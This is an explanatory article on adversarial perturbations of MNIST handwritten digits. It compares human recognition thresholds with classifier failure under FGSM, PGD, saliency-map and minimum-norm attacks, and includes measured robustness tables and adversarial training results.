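# When adversarially perturbed handwritten digits stop being recognisable to people

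## What does it mean for an attacked digit to become unrecognisable?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. With images, the attacker changes the brightness of some pixels within a fixed limit (the perturbation budget, ε), and a program that classified the original correctly puts the altered image in a different class. Such images drew attention because people usually still see what the original showed. But if the budget lets an attacker change any pixel by any amount, the attacker can turn a 3 into a 7, and nobody would then call the program wrong for classifying the image as a 7. So at some budget people stop recognising the original digit, and the questions are what that budget is and whether programs fail below or above it.

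Nearly all the evidence comes from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. MNIST is an old and easy recognition task, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) chose it for *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* because it was then the only vision task on which researchers had built classifiers that withstand more than negligible changes to an image. What people see in a heavily altered digit matters much more once some classifier can withstand changes that large.

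### An image as 784 numbers

American Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits in MNIST. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed how the makers of the dataset processed them. The original scans were pure black and white. The makers shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and centred it by its centre of gravity in a 28 by 28 pixel frame. Shrinking produced the greys, because a pixel in the smaller image that a stroke only partly covers gets a value between black and white. The set has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

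An MNIST image is a list of 784 brightness values. The files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them so that 0 is background and 1 is full ink. Of the 784 pixels, 384 are background because they lie outside the box that holds the digit. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between. An average image therefore has about 640 background pixels, 60 of solid ink and 80 of grey, with most of the grey presumably along the edges of strokes. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 makes little difference to a classifier's accuracy, according to *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

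A classifier here is a function that takes the 784 numbers and returns ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. Training uses many labelled images to adjust the function's internal weights and lower the loss, a number that is large when a wrong digit outscores the right one. This works well on ordinary digits. The compact network in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) gets 98.63% of the test images right.

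The attacker's main tool is the gradient of that cost with respect to the image, which is another list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each number is the rate at which the cost would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the number is negative, darkening the pixel raises the cost. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient quickly and use it to choose which way to change each pixel to make an error more likely. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why tiny changes can suffice in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a score is roughly a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in its worst direction shifts the score by εmn. For MNIST, n is 784, so slight changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the score.

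### Three ways to measure a change

To speak of a budget one needs a measure of size. Write Δ for the list of 784 differences between the altered image and the original. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the general formula for the family of measures that researchers use:

‖Δ‖p = (Σ |Δi|^p)^(1/p)

When p = 2, the Lp distance between two images is the ordinary Euclidean distance, given by the L2 norm. As p approaches infinity, the distance approaches the largest difference at any single pixel, given by the L∞ norm. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that differ.

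Suppose an attacker changes ten pixels by 0.5 each and leaves the other 774 alone. Then L0 is 10, because ten pixels differ, L2 is √(10 × 0.5²) = √2.5, or about 1.58, and L∞ is 0.5. If the attacker instead changes every pixel by 0.0565, L2 is again about 1.58, but L0 is 784 and L∞ is 0.0565. On a dark background, the first change looks like ten mid-grey dots and the second like a barely visible haze. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret a perturbation budget. For example, a budget of ε = 0.3 in L∞ allows an L2 norm of up to 8.4.

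All three norms also ignore where the changed pixels are. Ten grey dots scattered around the margin look like dust. The same ten in a row could close the open top of a 4 and make it start to look like a 9, but every norm gives both changes the same size. Sharif and colleagues saw how much placement can matter when they showed people two sets of altered digits. In one set, an algorithm had changed about 4.9% of the pixels. In the other, a team member had changed about 4.5% by hand, trying to mislead people as well as the classifier. People read 97% of the first set correctly and 3% of the second.

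### Unnoticed, noticed, unreadable, relabelled

Suppose the original is a 3. After a very small change, a person might not be able to tell the altered image from the original even with the two side by side. After a larger one, the person might see specks or haze but still read a 3 at once. Some changes make the digit unreadable, breaking up the strokes so badly that the person cannot say which digit it is. Others relabel the digit, so that the person reads a 5 with full confidence. "Unrecognisable" in everyday speech covers both cases, but an unreadable image has no right answer for the classifier to give, while a relabelled image has one that differs from its label in the dataset.

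Experiments tend to measure one of these outcomes and leave the others open. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), researchers recruited 330 people, showed each of them 50 images (not MNIST digits), and asked only whether someone had perturbed the image. The instructions included an example at 8/255, about 0.03, as a "highly perturbed" image. Answers to that question fix the point at which people notice. They give almost no information about reading, because a person can spot the alteration in every single image and still name every object. Goodfellow and colleagues worked with MNIST digits at an L∞ budget of 0.25, eight times as large, where the change is plainly visible on a flat background, and they wrote that people read such images "without difficulty". (They offered this as an observation and reported no measurement.)

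Failing to notice an alteration does not show that the digit is unchanged, either. If a 3 is carefully edited into a 5, the result may look like an ordinary 5, and someone who never saw the 3 could well judge it unaltered. A test in which people see one image at a time and report whether it looks altered might therefore pass an image whose digit has changed completely.

Sharif and colleagues tested whether people read an altered digit the same way as the original. They showed the two versions to separate groups and asked each person to pick the digit from a list of ten. They reasoned that the images are certainly dissimilar if the groups choose different labels, and probably similar if the labels match. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy for similarity. Finding out whether a guard would spot a disguise, for example, requires a separate experiment that tests whether people can tell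 altered images from unaltered ones.

A low reading score has its own ambiguity, since it can come from unreadable images or from relabelled ones. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, built images that lie far from the original while a network keeps its correct answer, and gave people a "cannot tell" button along with the class names. The human part of the work is a pilot with five participants, on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, so the numbers are only illustrative. At the largest change people named 8% of the images correctly. That looks much like the 3% for hand-edited digits, but the button shows what lay behind it: on 83% of the trials people chose "cannot tell". (With only twelve judgements at that level, this comes to ten people giving up, one right answer and one wrong one.)

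Sharif and colleagues provided no such button, but two other results suggest relabelling. Participants' 3% accuracy was well below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits, so they were seeing something definite that was not the original digit. They also remained confident, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits. When the same team degraded photographs until people identified only 57% correctly, confidence fell to 2.97.

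Borji reports no human readings of digits and instead uses a second network as a stand-in for people. At the largest changes, with an L2 length near 11 (seven times that of the ten-pixel example above), this network still classified about 94% of the MNIST images correctly. A network is a poor substitute for a human reader, but the result fits the general picture that a large change can leave a digit recognisable.

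### The human label and the human limit

Comparing people with classifiers requires a single human answer for each image, but people do not always agree. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digit-like images that trained networks score as borderline between two classes, such as halfway between a 3 and a 7, and collected 116,715 readings from 246 people. The readers gave conflicting answers on more than half of the 19,943 images. Everyone had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so nobody could report that an image looked like no particular digit. With about six readings per image, one person's guess also has a large effect on the result for that image.

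In Tramèr and colleagues' formal set-up, an ideal labeller assigns every possible image either a digit or a "garbage" class, for images that no one can label. To handle disagreement in practice, they asked 40 people and accepted a digit only if at least 70% gave it. From here on, the human label similarly means the digit that an agreed majority report, or "none" if no digit reaches the threshold. All evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered test images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. So if altered digits from the same test set come out as "none", the alteration is the likely cause.

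The 70% threshold is a choice, though. An image that 60% of people call a 3 and 40% call a 5 is labelled "none" under this rule, as pure static would be. For part of their analysis, Tramèr and colleagues use the most common answer instead, which would make that image a 3.

With a human label in hand, the human limit has an exact definition. Let x be an image whose original label is y, and let H(·) be the human label. Then

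ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : H(x + Δ) is neither y nor "none" }

ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes people read x as a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, so in the L0 norm ε*(x) for that 3 is at most 20, though someone might find a smaller change that also works. In general, any change that makes people read a different digit gives an upper bound on ε*(x), but failing to find such a change below a given size doesn't show that none exists.

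The limit also differs from image to image. Presumably a 1 needs only a short bar to become a 7, while a fat 0 needs a much larger change to become a 1. No change smaller than ε*(x) relabels the digit. Above that size some change does, but many others of the same size leave the digit legible, like the dust in the margin.

Because "none" does not count in the definition, ε*(x) does not measure when a digit becomes unreadable, and people may well stop recognising the original digit at a smaller perturbation. For example, the smallest change that turns a 3 into an agreed 5 can be applied gradually, at a tenth of its strength, then two tenths, and so on. At the start at least 70% of people say 3, and at the end at least 70% say 5. If opinion shifts smoothly, at some point neither digit has 70%, and the human label is "none". In L2 or L∞, these in-between images are less than ε*(x) from the original.

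### What robustness tests take for granted

A standard robustness test doesn't check whether people can still recognise the attacked images. The tester picks a norm and a budget ε and, for each test image, searches for a change within the budget that makes the classifier's answer differ from the original label. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the search fails. In *Evasion Attacks*, the network's accuracy falls from 98.63% to 32.47% when an attack follows the gradient in 20 small steps within an L∞ budget of 0.15. Treating this drop as the network's failure assumes that the attacked images still show the digits they were labelled as.

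So the test assumes that ε is below ε*(x) for every image x. Strictly, as Tramèr and colleagues state it, the assumption is that every change within the budget leaves the human label as it was, which rules out unreadable digits as well as relabelled ones. Researchers have generally been open about this assumption. Eykholt and colleagues note that the true label may change if ε is large enough, and then assume that their ε is small enough. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, as using a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points", so nobody checks the altered digit itself.

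One argument for the assumption on MNIST comes from the image format. Goodfellow and colleagues call the pixels "essentially binary", meaning ink or no ink. With an L∞ budget of 0.25, a background pixel can rise to at most 0.25 and a full-ink pixel can fall to no less than 0.75. The two remain at least 0.5 apart, so a reader should be able to recover the strokes. I think this argument holds for pixels that start at exactly 0 or 1.

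The average image also has about 80 grey pixels, which an attack can more easily push across the midpoint. A pixel at 0.4, for example, can end up on either side. The argument also assumes that people read a digit by rounding its pixels, and they do not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* contains altered digits that a person labels differently from the originals, even though the alterations disappear when a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

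The assumption has to hold for every image, so a single relabelled digit within the budget makes it false. The 3 that turns into a 5 is a counterexample in the L0 norm, because its 20 changed pixels are within the range of budgets that researchers commonly report. One such image hardly changes a score averaged over 10,000 images. But if many test digits have a human limit below the tested budget, the score becomes unreliable, because a classifier that still answers "3" when people see a 5 gets credit for a wrong answer.

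## How do gradient attacks change the strokes of a digit?

A gradient attack works on individual pixels and has no description of a stroke. It computes the gradient, which gives one slope for each of the 784 pixels, and uses a rule to turn those slopes into pixel changes. Different rules distribute the allowed change differently. One greys the whole image, while another turns about thirty pixels white and leaves the rest unchanged. A person looking at the two results would be unlikely to guess that both came from the same kind of calculation.

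### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each slope. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the image x. The attacked image is

x′ = min(1, max(0, x + ε · sign(g)))

Each pixel brightens by ε if its slope is positive and darkens by ε if its slope is negative, regardless of how steep the slope is. A pixel with zero slope doesn't change. The min and max then clip the result, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0 so that the image stays valid. Clipping is optional in CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), so two people who run FGSM at the same ε can get different images.

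In the linear case, a digit's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the 784 weights have an average magnitude of 0.05, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 against the sign of its weight lowers the correct digit's score by up to 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. With random noise of the same strength, a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, so the changes mostly cancel. If the weights all have the same magnitude, the score typically shifts by about 0.14, one twenty-eighth as much. Yet the two images would look much alike to a person, because they differ only in which pixels went up and which went down.

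Clipping reduces the 3.92 drop in the correct digit's score, because a background pixel is already at 0 and cannot darken, and a solid-ink pixel cannot brighten. If half the signs are positive and half negative, about 320 of an average image's 640 background pixels can change, along with 30 of its 60 solid-ink pixels and most of its 80 grey ones. With about 430 pixels changing, the score falls by about 2.15. So if the correct digit led its nearest rival by 3 and the rival's score did not change, the attack would succeed without clipping and fail with it.

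Because of the same limits, background can only brighten and solid ink can only fade, so FGSM produces a speckled grey haze around the digit and blotches of weaker ink inside it. The strokes keep their position and width but lose contrast. A brightened background pixel and a faded ink pixel differ by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.9 at ε = 0.05, 0.7 at ε = 0.15 and 0.4 at ε = 0.3. The edges of the strokes degrade most because their grey pixels can either brighten or darken, which makes the outline ragged.

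In a typical case from *Evasion Attacks*, the network classified an unaltered 7 correctly with a confidence of 0.9986. After an FGSM step of 0.15, it classified the image as a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069. A 7 differs from a 1 mostly in the bar across the top. Where that bar was solid ink, its brightness was still at least 0.85 after the attack, while the empty background around it had a brightness of at most 0.15.

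The speckle looks meaningless to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, where the attack pattern is just the signs of the weights. They remarked that an observer would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) disagreed and attributed the speckle to the sign function. The weights in a border roughly three to five pixels wide are close to zero but not exactly zero. Taking their signs makes the changes there as large as those in the middle of the image, and the result looks like static. When they used the actual gradient values instead, the average 3 became visible in attacked 7s, and the average 7 in attacked 3s.

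Their classifier makes this easy because they initialised its weights to the average 3 minus the average 7. However, they report that training from scratch with a penalty on large weights gives about the same result. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) finds that the changes that fool other linear classifiers on MNIST are similar. They are plainly visible and roughly resemble the weights of a classifier that compares each image with the class averages.

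Galloway and colleagues also have a measurement that bears on the border static. They built a step that left the near-zero slopes small and capped every change at 0.25. It made their classifier misread 58.9% of the test digits, against 59.1% for FGSM, and its average L2 distortion was 4.00% rather than 4.57%. Some of the haze that a person sees around an attacked digit, then, contributes almost nothing to the error. (They thought the images from the trimmed attack ambiguous even to people, but they did not test this.)

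### How large the change is after clipping

If all 784 pixels change by ε, the L2 size of the change is √784 × ε, or 28ε. This is the largest L2 change possible within an L∞ budget of ε, so the maximum is 2.8 at a budget of 0.1 and 8.4 at 0.3. FGSM produces a smaller change when clipping limits how far some pixels move. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured the changes that remained after clipping, averaged over 1,000 MNIST test images. They also report the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. Dividing it by ε gives the equivalent number of full-sized pixel steps.

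| Budget ε (L∞) | Ceiling 28ε | Measured L2 | Share of ceiling | L1 divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0078 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 77% | 468 |
| 0.0157 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 76% | 461 |
| 0.0314 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 76% | 455 |
| 0.0627 | 1.76 | 1.33 | 75% | 450 |
| 0.1255 | 3.51 | 2.63 | 75% | 445 |

The last column is close to the rough count of 430 pixels above. In effect, FGSM changes a little over half the pixels, and clipping blocks most of the rest. The share falls slightly as the budget grows, presumably because more of the grey pixels reach 0 or 1 before moving the full distance. If the share stayed near 75%, a budget of 0.3 would give an L2 size of about 6.3 rather than 8.4.

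A perturbation can still reach the full 28ε after clipping. If every background pixel brightens by 0.3 and every ink pixel fades by 0.3, clipping affects none of them and the L2 change reaches its ceiling of 8.4. The result is the same digit in lower contrast, pale grey on dark grey, which a person could presumably read with little trouble. FGSM makes a smaller L2 change than this, but a messier one.

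Ismalej and colleagues tried another single-step attack that keeps the slopes' relative sizes, scaling them so that the steepest pixel moves by ε and the others move proportionally less. At the largest L∞ budget in the table, its measured L2 size was 0.64, about a quarter of FGSM's 2.63 at the same budget. FGSM covers the whole image in haze, while this attack makes its larger changes at a small number of pixels and barely alters the rest. It is therefore hard to judge how altered a digit looks from the L∞ budget without also knowing the attack.

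### Projected gradient descent

FGSM reads the slopes once, at the original image, and relies on them for the whole step. In a neural network the slopes change as the image changes, so a long step can overshoot or go the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. Let x be the original image, x(k) the image after k steps, g(k) the gradient there and α the length of a step. Then

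z = x(k) + α · sign(g(k))

x(k+1) = min(1, max(0, min(x + ε, max(x − ε, z))))

The inner min and max keep each pixel within ε of its original value, and the outer pair keeps its brightness in the valid range. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) gives the update with the two clips nested in this order. The order makes no difference, because the original pixel value lies within both limits.

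On a linear classifier the slopes never change, so PGD with enough steps reaches the same image that FGSM reaches in one. On a network the two attacks give different results. In *Evasion Attacks*, an FGSM step of 0.15 reduced the network's accuracy to 60.20%, while PGD with the same budget reduced it to the 32.47% mentioned earlier.

That experiment used 20 steps of 0.01 and started each attack from a random point within the budget, so a PGD image has some grain before the first step. Under a budget of 0.15, a background pixel that starts at 0.06 reaches 0.15 after nine steps and stays there if its slope remains positive. The pixel stays near 0.06 if the slope keeps changing sign, and falls to 0 after six steps if the slope remains negative. PGD therefore leaves black background pixels at a range of greys, whereas FGSM sets each one to either 0 or ε.

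Gradients are probably steadier from step to step at pixels on or beside a stroke, since brightening or darkening those pixels changes the shape that the network responds to. Those pixels would reach the full perturbation budget while pixels far out in the margin move back and forth, so the haze would be concentrated near the strokes. This is an inference from the update rule, and no measurement on digits supports it.

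Experiments on photographs offer some support. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) split perturbations from several attacks into the part over the object and the part over the background. They gave every pixel the same step size, 0.02. The object part lowered the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. The background part lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered more of the picture.

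As the budget grows, the number and size of the attack's steps start to affect how the image looks. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so a background pixel that starts at 0 can reach only 0.2 even under a budget of 0.3, and the image looks cleaner than the budget suggests. Menn and colleagues used the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD that has no random start. Their 50 steps of 0.008 could move a pixel by 0.4, twice their MNIST budget of 0.2, so a pixel whose gradient kept the same sign had more than enough steps to reach the limit.

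### The saliency-map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) took nearly the opposite approach, altering as few pixels as possible, each by as much as possible. Its method, usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), starts with a target digit, such as a 7 for an image of a 0. For every pixel, it computes how fast each of the ten scores, rather than the loss, would rise if that pixel brightened, giving a 784-by-10 table of slopes.

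The attack then selects a pair of pixels to brighten. For each pair, let A be the sum of the two pixels' slopes for the target digit, and B the sum of their slopes for all the other digits. A pair qualifies only if A is positive and B is negative, so that brightening it raises the target digit's output and lowers the combined output of the others. JSMA picks the qualifying pair with the largest A × |B|.

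Papernot and colleagues search for pairs of pixels because very few single pixels would pass such a test. In their example, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other digits, so it fails on B. A second pixel has slopes of −0.5 and −6, so it fails on A. Together they have A = 4.5 and B = −5.9, so the pair passes, and the product of the two magnitudes is about 26.6.

The attack adds 1 to both pixels, and clipping then leaves them fully white whatever they were before. It removes them from the list of candidates, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the network classifies the image as the target digit or the limit on changed pixels is reached. In the main experiment the limit was 14.5% of the pixels, or 56 rounds of two. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of the 784.

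These images are easy to tell from the hazy ones because most of the frame is unchanged and bright specks are scattered over it, often with no stroke near them. A bigger budget adds more specks but doesn't make them brighter. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the attacked images than in the originals. A lone white pixel on black adds 4 to that sum, one for each neighbour. If all 32 changed pixels go from black to white, the change has an L2 size of √32, or about 5.7. That is over twice what Ismalej and colleagues measured for FGSM at 0.1255, even though 96% of the image is untouched.

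The specks are not scattered at random, though. When Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on a completely black image, they could clearly recognise the target digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Adding ink one pair of pixels at a time to raise a network's score can therefore produce a legible digit, at least when the image contains no other digit. On real images, the attack stops as soon as the network's classification changes, usually long before anything like a complete stroke has formed.

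The attack can also run in reverse and turn pixels black. This succeeded less often, in 64.7% of attempts, and the successful attacks changed 3.62% of the pixels, about 28. Papernot and colleagues thought the damage was harder to spot. A gap in a stroke can pass for uneven handwriting, unlike a white dot in the margin. But an average digit has only about 140 pixels with any ink in them, so removing 28 erases a fifth of the digit, whereas adding 32 specks fills a twentieth of the background.

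Adding ink cannot erase a stroke, which may explain why the attack had the most trouble producing a 1 or a 7 and the least trouble producing a 0, 8 or 9.

### Minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD take a budget and do as much harm as they can within it. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces an error:

minimise ‖Δ‖, subject to: the classifier's answer for x + Δ is not y, and every pixel of x + Δ lies between 0 and 1

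Papernot and colleagues state nearly the same problem, with a chosen target digit in place of "not y". JSMA measures the size of a change by the number of pixels altered, and it solves the problem only approximately. It never restores a pixel it has changed, so a smaller set of pixels might also have worked.

In the L2 norm, a linear classifier has an exact solution when clipping does not interfere. The smallest change that lowers a score by s is

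Δ = −s · w / ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖ its L2 norm, and the change has length s / ‖w‖. Each pixel moves in proportion to its weight. To see what this does to an image, keep the average weight at 0.05 but spread the weights unevenly: 100 pixels near the strokes have weights of 0.3, and the other 684 have weights of about 0.013. Suppose the attacker needs to lower the score by 2. FGSM needs a step of about 0.05 at every pixel, with an L2 size of 1.43. The minimum-norm change moves the 100 important pixels by about 0.066 and the others by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in the file. Its L2 size is 0.66. The haze over the margins disappears, and what remains is a faint smudge on and around the strokes.

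For neural networks, attackers have to approximate. DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current image, takes the shortest step to the estimated boundary between two answers, and repeats. It then lengthens the total change slightly, by 2% in the runs of Menn and colleagues, so that the image lands just across the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the change plus c times a penalty, and the penalty disappears once the answer is wrong by a chosen margin κ. (Menn and colleagues list c = 0 for their MNIST runs. Taken literally, this would switch the penalty off and leave every image unaltered, so it is probably a misprint.)

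This attack changes each image by a different amount rather than using a common perturbation budget. The change is very small for a digit the classifier only just gets right and larger for one it classifies firmly. Raising κ strengthens the attack by pushing the image further past the decision boundary, which also darkens the smudges. When κ is 0, the classifier's top two scores are almost level, but a person may still see an ordinary 3.

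### Averaging perturbations across networks

If attacks work partly by weakening strokes, the perturbation itself should contain some trace of the digit beneath the noise. Menn and colleagues looked for this trace by averaging perturbations. They trained 101 networks of the same design on MNIST, differing only in their random starting weights, and set one aside for scoring. They took the first ten test digits of each class, made 20 noisy copies of every digit, attacked each copy on each of the other 100 networks, and averaged each digit's 2,000 perturbations into one. Averaging should cancel noise that differs from network to network and keep whatever the networks have in common.

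The averaged perturbations looked like the digit in negative. They darkened the places where the original had ink, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. To measure it, they rescaled the perturbations for display and counted how often the scoring network classified them as the original digit. For BIM, the rate was 57% for averaged perturbations and 18% for those from a single model. For DeepFool, it was 68% and 17%. Averaging did not raise the rate for CW, which was 44% with averaging and 46% without. Menn and colleagues noted that CW's single-model perturbations already had clear shapes and little noise.

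We would expect low noise from an attack that moves pixels in proportion to their slopes instead of using only the slopes' signs. But DeepFool's single-model score was as low as BIM's, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Clipping may also contribute. On a black-and-white digit, a clipped change can only fade ink and brighten background, so even random noise, clipped and averaged over enough copies, would leave a faint negative of the digit. Menn and colleagues knew of this problem and left the images unclipped in their main experiment on photographs, and they describe the MNIST set-up as broadly the same. However, the standard version of CW has a built-in limit that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Unless they changed that, some of the resemblance in the CW perturbations comes from the brightness limits rather than from what the networks learned.

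Only a model scored the MNIST perturbations. It had the same design as the networks under attack, which could have made their perturbations easier for it to classify. Menn and colleagues tested people on the photographs. Given averaged BIM perturbations and a list of 20 classes, participants named the right class 80.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a network. If the same holds for digits, the MNIST figures underestimate how often people would recognise the perturbations, but nobody tested that. The participants also saw the perturbation by itself, averaged and brightened for display, whereas in an attacked image it lies faintly over the original strokes.

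The averages sometimes contained strokes that the original digit lacked. For one handwritten 1, the BIM average showed a blurred 4 and the CW average a clear 7. Menn and colleagues call this the generation effect. In photographs, they found it mainly in attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer. Papernot and colleagues found 1s among the easiest digits to turn into something else by adding ink.

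## How large must a perturbation be before a classifier fails?

A classifier misreads some digits after a tiny change and others only after a large one, so it has no single perturbation size at which it fails. A tester can raise the maximum allowed change in steps and record how many digits the classifier still gets right at each step. *Evasion Attacks* reports these results for a compact network that was trained for two passes over ordinary digits and has no defence.

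| Budget ε (L∞) | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 97.58% | 97.67% |
| 0.05 | 93.90% | 95.03% |
| 0.10 | 75.14% | 84.62% |
| 0.15 | 32.47% | 60.20% |
| 0.20 | 6.02% | 27.89% |
| 0.30 | 0.41% | 1.72% |

The network loses little accuracy at perturbation budgets up to 0.05 and most of its accuracy between 0.10 and 0.20. If accuracy falls linearly between the measured budgets, it passes 50% at about 0.13 under PGD and about 0.17 under FGSM. PGD's random starting point has little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 32.36% and 32.54% at a budget of 0.15 over five different starts.

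The median adversarial distance is the perturbation budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. To measure it directly, a tester finds the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel each test image, then takes the median size. An image that the classifier already mislabels counts as 0, and an image that no attack can cause it to mislabel counts as infinity.

### Failure budgets in 2018

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, measured this distance for six classifiers in all three norms. They used many attacks, including some that followed the gradient, some that estimated it from how the scores changed when pixels were altered, some that reused a perturbation from another network, and some that used only the classifier's final answers. For each image they kept the smallest change that any attack found.

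Two of the six classifiers were baselines. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The third was a network that rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the digit. Madry and colleagues had trained the fourth on adversarially perturbed images, and it was then the best-known defence. Schott and colleagues developed the last two. ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", learns a separate model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Binary ABS does the same after rounding the pixels.

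| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Median L∞ | Median L2 | Median L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Network with binarised input | 98.5% | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 0.19 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Madry's adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 |

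Newer classifiers do better in L∞, but these older figures still show how much the answer depends on the norm. In L∞, Madry's network tolerates changes about four times as large as the ordinary network does, but in L2 it tolerates only slightly larger ones. In L0 it is the weakest of the six, and changing four of the 784 pixels is enough to fool it on half of the digits. This is probably because its training covered changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, whereas an L0 attacker can turn a black pixel fully white.

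Rounding the input gives the same L∞ median as Madry's training, because it removes any change that doesn't push a pixel past the midpoint. In L2, the rounding network does slightly worse than the ordinary one, because an attacker can concentrate on the few grey pixels already close to the midpoint.

The ordinary network's median of 0.08 is well below the 0.13 that the PGD column above implies for the network in *Evasion Attacks*. Schott and colleagues used more attacks, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since FGSM alone gave them a median of 0.10, compared with about 0.17 for the *Evasion Attacks* network. Two undefended networks can evidently be about equally accurate on clean digits but fail at quite different perturbation sizes.

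### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has done the worst possible damage within a budget. With θ for the network's weights and fθ for the function they define, the objective is

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(fθ(x + Δ), y) ]

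Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training approximates it with an attack. At each step, the program takes a batch of digits, runs PGD against the current network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping their original labels. The old perturbations then work less well, and the program computes new ones for the next batch.

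Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks this way, with the same design as Madry's but different L∞ budgets. Training lasted ten passes over the data, and the attacker had only a third of the budget in the first pass, to speed up training. After that, PGD took 40 steps, each 1/16 of the budget long. The steps add up to 2.5 times the budget, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. They then attacked the finished networks at 0.3 and 0.4.

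| Budget in training | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The protection ends almost exactly at the perturbation size used in training. A network trained at 0.3 classifies 92% of the digits correctly under attack at 0.3, but only 7% when the limit is raised to 0.4. Its accuracy stays nearly flat and then collapses, whereas that of the undefended network in *Evasion Attacks* declines over a wide range of perturbation sizes. This collapse can happen because the training objective doesn't reward resistance to changes larger than ε.

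It seems a network can be trained to withstand a perturbation of 0.4. The network trained at 0.4 keeps 90% accuracy at that size and does marginally better at 0.3 than the one trained for 0.3.

A network trained to resist perturbations measured in one norm can still fail against those measured in another. When Tramèr and colleagues let an attacker change any 25 pixels, a network trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 classified none of the digits correctly. A network trained against L2 changes of up to 2 classified 40% correctly under the same attack, but only 1% under an L∞ attack at 0.3.

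### A single threshold can reverse a ranking

Most robustness tests report accuracy at a single maximum perturbation size, which for MNIST is usually 0.3 in L∞. Madry's network beats Binary ABS at that size, with 88% against 77%. Schott and colleagues point out that Binary ABS would have been far ahead at 0.35. Madry's network had been trained on perturbations up to 0.3, so the usual test left out the slightly larger ones that it handles poorly. At 0.4, Binary ABS still had 60% accuracy in Schott and colleagues' experiments, while Tramèr and colleagues measured 7% for a network trained at 0.3.

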